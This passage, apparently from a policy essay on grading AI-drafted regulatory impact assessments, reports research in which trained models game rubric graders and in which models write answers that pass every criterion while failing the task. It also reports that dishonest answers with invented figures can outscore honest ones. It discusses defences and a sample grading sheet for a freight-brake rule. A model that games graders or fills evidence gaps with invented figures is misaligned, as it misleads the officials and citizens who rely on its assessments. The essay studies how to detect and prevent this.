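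The table shows the stronger grader's scores for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters. The first three rows are averages over steps 400 to 600, when gaming was well under way.

| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at every step | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% ignored | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% ignored | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| All criteria, at the best point in training | 31.2% | 67.5% |

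Rubric Dropout slowed the damage but did not prevent it. With half the criteria ignored, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21 or 22 points in ordinary training. Based on the last row, a simpler remedy may be to stop ordinary training at its best point, although finding that point requires paying for the stronger grader. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, at 27.0% in medicine. Each result comes from a single training run.

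A government office that only buys a model can't use Rubric Dropout, because it doesn't control the model's training. It could imitate it by giving the drafter comments on a different random half of the criteria in each round of revision, but nobody appears to have tested this. The office can still use a stronger, independent grader at intervals, since that requires only access to a second model.

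The second defence repairs the criteria before anyone uses them. Rubric Armor, by a different team of Yang and colleagues, works in rounds:

1. One model writes an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task.
2. A second model, which hasn't seen the criteria, checks that the answer really is bad.
3. A third revises the criteria to detect the fault.
4. The grader scores the bad answer again, which must now lose points, and a reviewing model checks that the sound criteria survived.

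The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. The researchers tested it on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Criteria from Rubric Armor gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for criteria that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better wording. Models trained on the repaired criteria also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

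The first model had to write out the bad answer for the repair to work well. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no repair. An office that asks a model to "list the weaknesses of this scorecard" is therefore unlikely to get much from the reply.

Rubric Armor works by prompting alone, so an office can use it on its own scorecard. The office could ask a model to write the worst assessment of the brake rule that would still earn full marks. The model might produce the earlier passage that valued every derailment at $25 million, whether or not the train carried chemicals. After an economist confirmed the fault, the office could add a criterion such as "Each benefit uses a damage estimate for the kind of train it covers." The experiments repaired a separate list of criteria for each question, but a government scorecard has to work for many rules.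 The office should therefore word each repair more generally, such as "Each benefit uses an estimate for the cases it covers," and try it on several old assessments before adopting it.

ImpossibleRubrics is a test, not a fix, that Qin and colleagues built from questions the supplied documents can't settle. On 45 hard questions, they added an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence. The share of questions on which a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

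When criteria were based on a statement of exactly what the evidence could support, they were never exploited on those 45 questions. This approach is more of an ideal than a method, because somebody first has to establish what the evidence supports, which is most of the work in an impact assessment.

An office can easily adapt this test by removing the benefit data from an old assessment's sources and having graders score two versions, one that admits the gap and one that fills it with an invented figure. If the version with the invented figure scores higher, the scorecard needs repair. Qin and colleagues also wrote 48 questions that do have answers, to catch criteria that reward refusing to answer. The office needs a similar control, with the data left in, or its scorecard may reward agencies for never estimating anything.

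### Hidden or published criteria

The best argument for keeping grading criteria secret is that a drafter can't copy criteria it has never seen. The European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board doesn't publish its checklist. *Role of the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, published by the Dublin think tank IIEA, reports that the board reviewed 384 impact assessments from 2016 to 2022 and gave 144 of them (37.5%) a negative first opinion. The rate was 42% in 2016 and 34% in 2022, so departments had not learned to satisfy the board in advance, unless the board became stricter as they improved.

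The secrecy mostly ends once a department has received its first opinion. The board gave only nine negative second opinions in those years, but we can't tell from that count whether the departments fixed the analysis or merely answered the comments. AI also makes the checklist harder to protect. The board publishes its opinions after the Commission adopts a proposal, and anyone could give a model several hundred of them and ask it to reconstruct the criteria. The Regulatory Policy Committee openly advises British departments to read its past opinions for the same purpose.

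The case for publishing the checklist is that it would help outsiders check the board's work. Danciu and colleagues point out that the secrecy mainly affects outsiders, who can't be sure what the board examines. They also report doubts about the board's independence. Five of its nine members, including the chair, are Commission officials, and critics note that officials can expect to return to their old services. The European Commission's *What it does* describes safeguards against this, including full-time work on the board and a single three-year term. But if the board were lenient towards a proposal that the Commission's president wanted, an outsider without the checklist would struggle to prove it.

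British experience suggests that grading criteria can remain useful after publication. The Regulatory Policy Committee reports that about 30% of departments' first submissions fail, even though departments can read its criteria beforehand. Many fail on the rationale and the options, where a department needs evidence as well as the right headings. But we can infer little from this about AI drafts, which may meet published criteria far more often without offering better evidence.

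The office should publish the criteria, the scale and the minimums, and keep secret only which figures it will trace and which test cases it will use. Students know the syllabus but not the exam questions, and few people think this unfair. After releasing the grade, the office should publish those figures and test cases, along with its reasons for each score, so that departments can challenge their grades and citizens can check whether the office treated departments alike.

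### Who should grade

An oversight body is best placed to run the first seven steps, because it sees drafts before publication and can demand the data behind them. Its weakness is that it belongs to the government whose work it grades. The OECD wants such a body to be close to the centre of government and free from political influence, but these aims conflict when the centre wants a rule quickly. Making overrides visible would partly address this. According to the European Commission, once a proposal has received two negative opinions from the EU's oversight body, only one named vice-president may put it to the Commission for a decision.

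Auditors are further from the pressure and have staff who are used to tracing numbers, but they usually review a rule only after it is in force. They could regrade a random sample of the oversight body's cases each year and take charge of the later checks. Legislatures can ask questions in public, as members of the House of Lords did in April 2022 when they questioned the Regulatory Policy Committee's chair about the quality of assessments (Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2022). Few legislators have time to trace 15 figures, so they are better suited to asking why a minister overrode a failing grade. Outside researchers can test whether the scorecard works if the office releases its records, but they cannot make an agency hand over its prompts.

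Current proposals for AI in rulemaking focus more on the agency's own review than on outside grading. Ascher's essay recommends that reviewers see the prompts used for a draft, that staff ask the model the same question more than once to expose uncertainty, and that senior staff check the output again when it affects the substance of a rule. It would also limit AI use to what staff have time to evaluate. Fourie and colleagues want governments to remain able to do the work without the model. Both sets of proposals are sound, but they depend on agency leaders choosing to adopt them, and Ascher doesn't suggest that courts enforce the essay's principles.

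Grading all 702 rules in the US regulatory plan for 2026 would take about 20 full-time staff, at six and a half days per rule. The real number would be lower, since many of those rules don't need a full assessment. If a government can't spare enough staff to check its drafts, it should produce fewer of them.

### A sample grading sheet

This sheet is for an invented AI draft of the rule requiring new brakes on all freight trains. The grade is for deciding whether the transport secretary can rely on the assessment. Two economists scored it separately and agreed on every score below.

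| Item | Result | Minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 4 | 2 | Pass |
| Alternatives | 4 | 2 | Pass |
| Benefits | 4 | 2 | Pass |
| Costs | 4 | 2 | Pass |
| **Total** | **16 out of 20** | None | |
| Evidence that the brakes will prevent derailments | 1 | 2 | **Fail** |
| Who bears the costs | 1 | 2 | **Fail** |
| Faults | No invented sources; 30 pages of padding | No invented sources | Pass |
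| Random sample | 15 of 15 figures supported | 15 of 15 | Pass |
| Reader without the scorecard | "Nothing here shows that the brakes work" | | Objection |
| Records | 40 drafts; department submitted the highest-scoring | Complete record | Pass |
| Later check | Cost per train after 1 year, derailments after 5 | Date, data and named official | Pass |
| **Decision** | | | **Return to department** |

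The total is well above the 10.7 average for Ellig's human-written rules and only two points below the best of them. The six sub-questions on benefits scored 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1, and the five on costs scored 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1, so each criterion still averages 4 despite the failure in each.

The draft earned a 1 for evidence because its studies show only that derailments are expensive. Every sampled figure matched its source, but that check can't show whether a study is relevant. The draft earned the other 1 for a single paragraph stating that the rule would not burden any group unfairly.

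Rewriting won't fix either score. The department needs accident records from railways that already use the brakes, and freight prices from before and after an earlier safety rule. If no railway uses the brakes yet, the department could fit them to a few trains and measure how quickly those trains stop.
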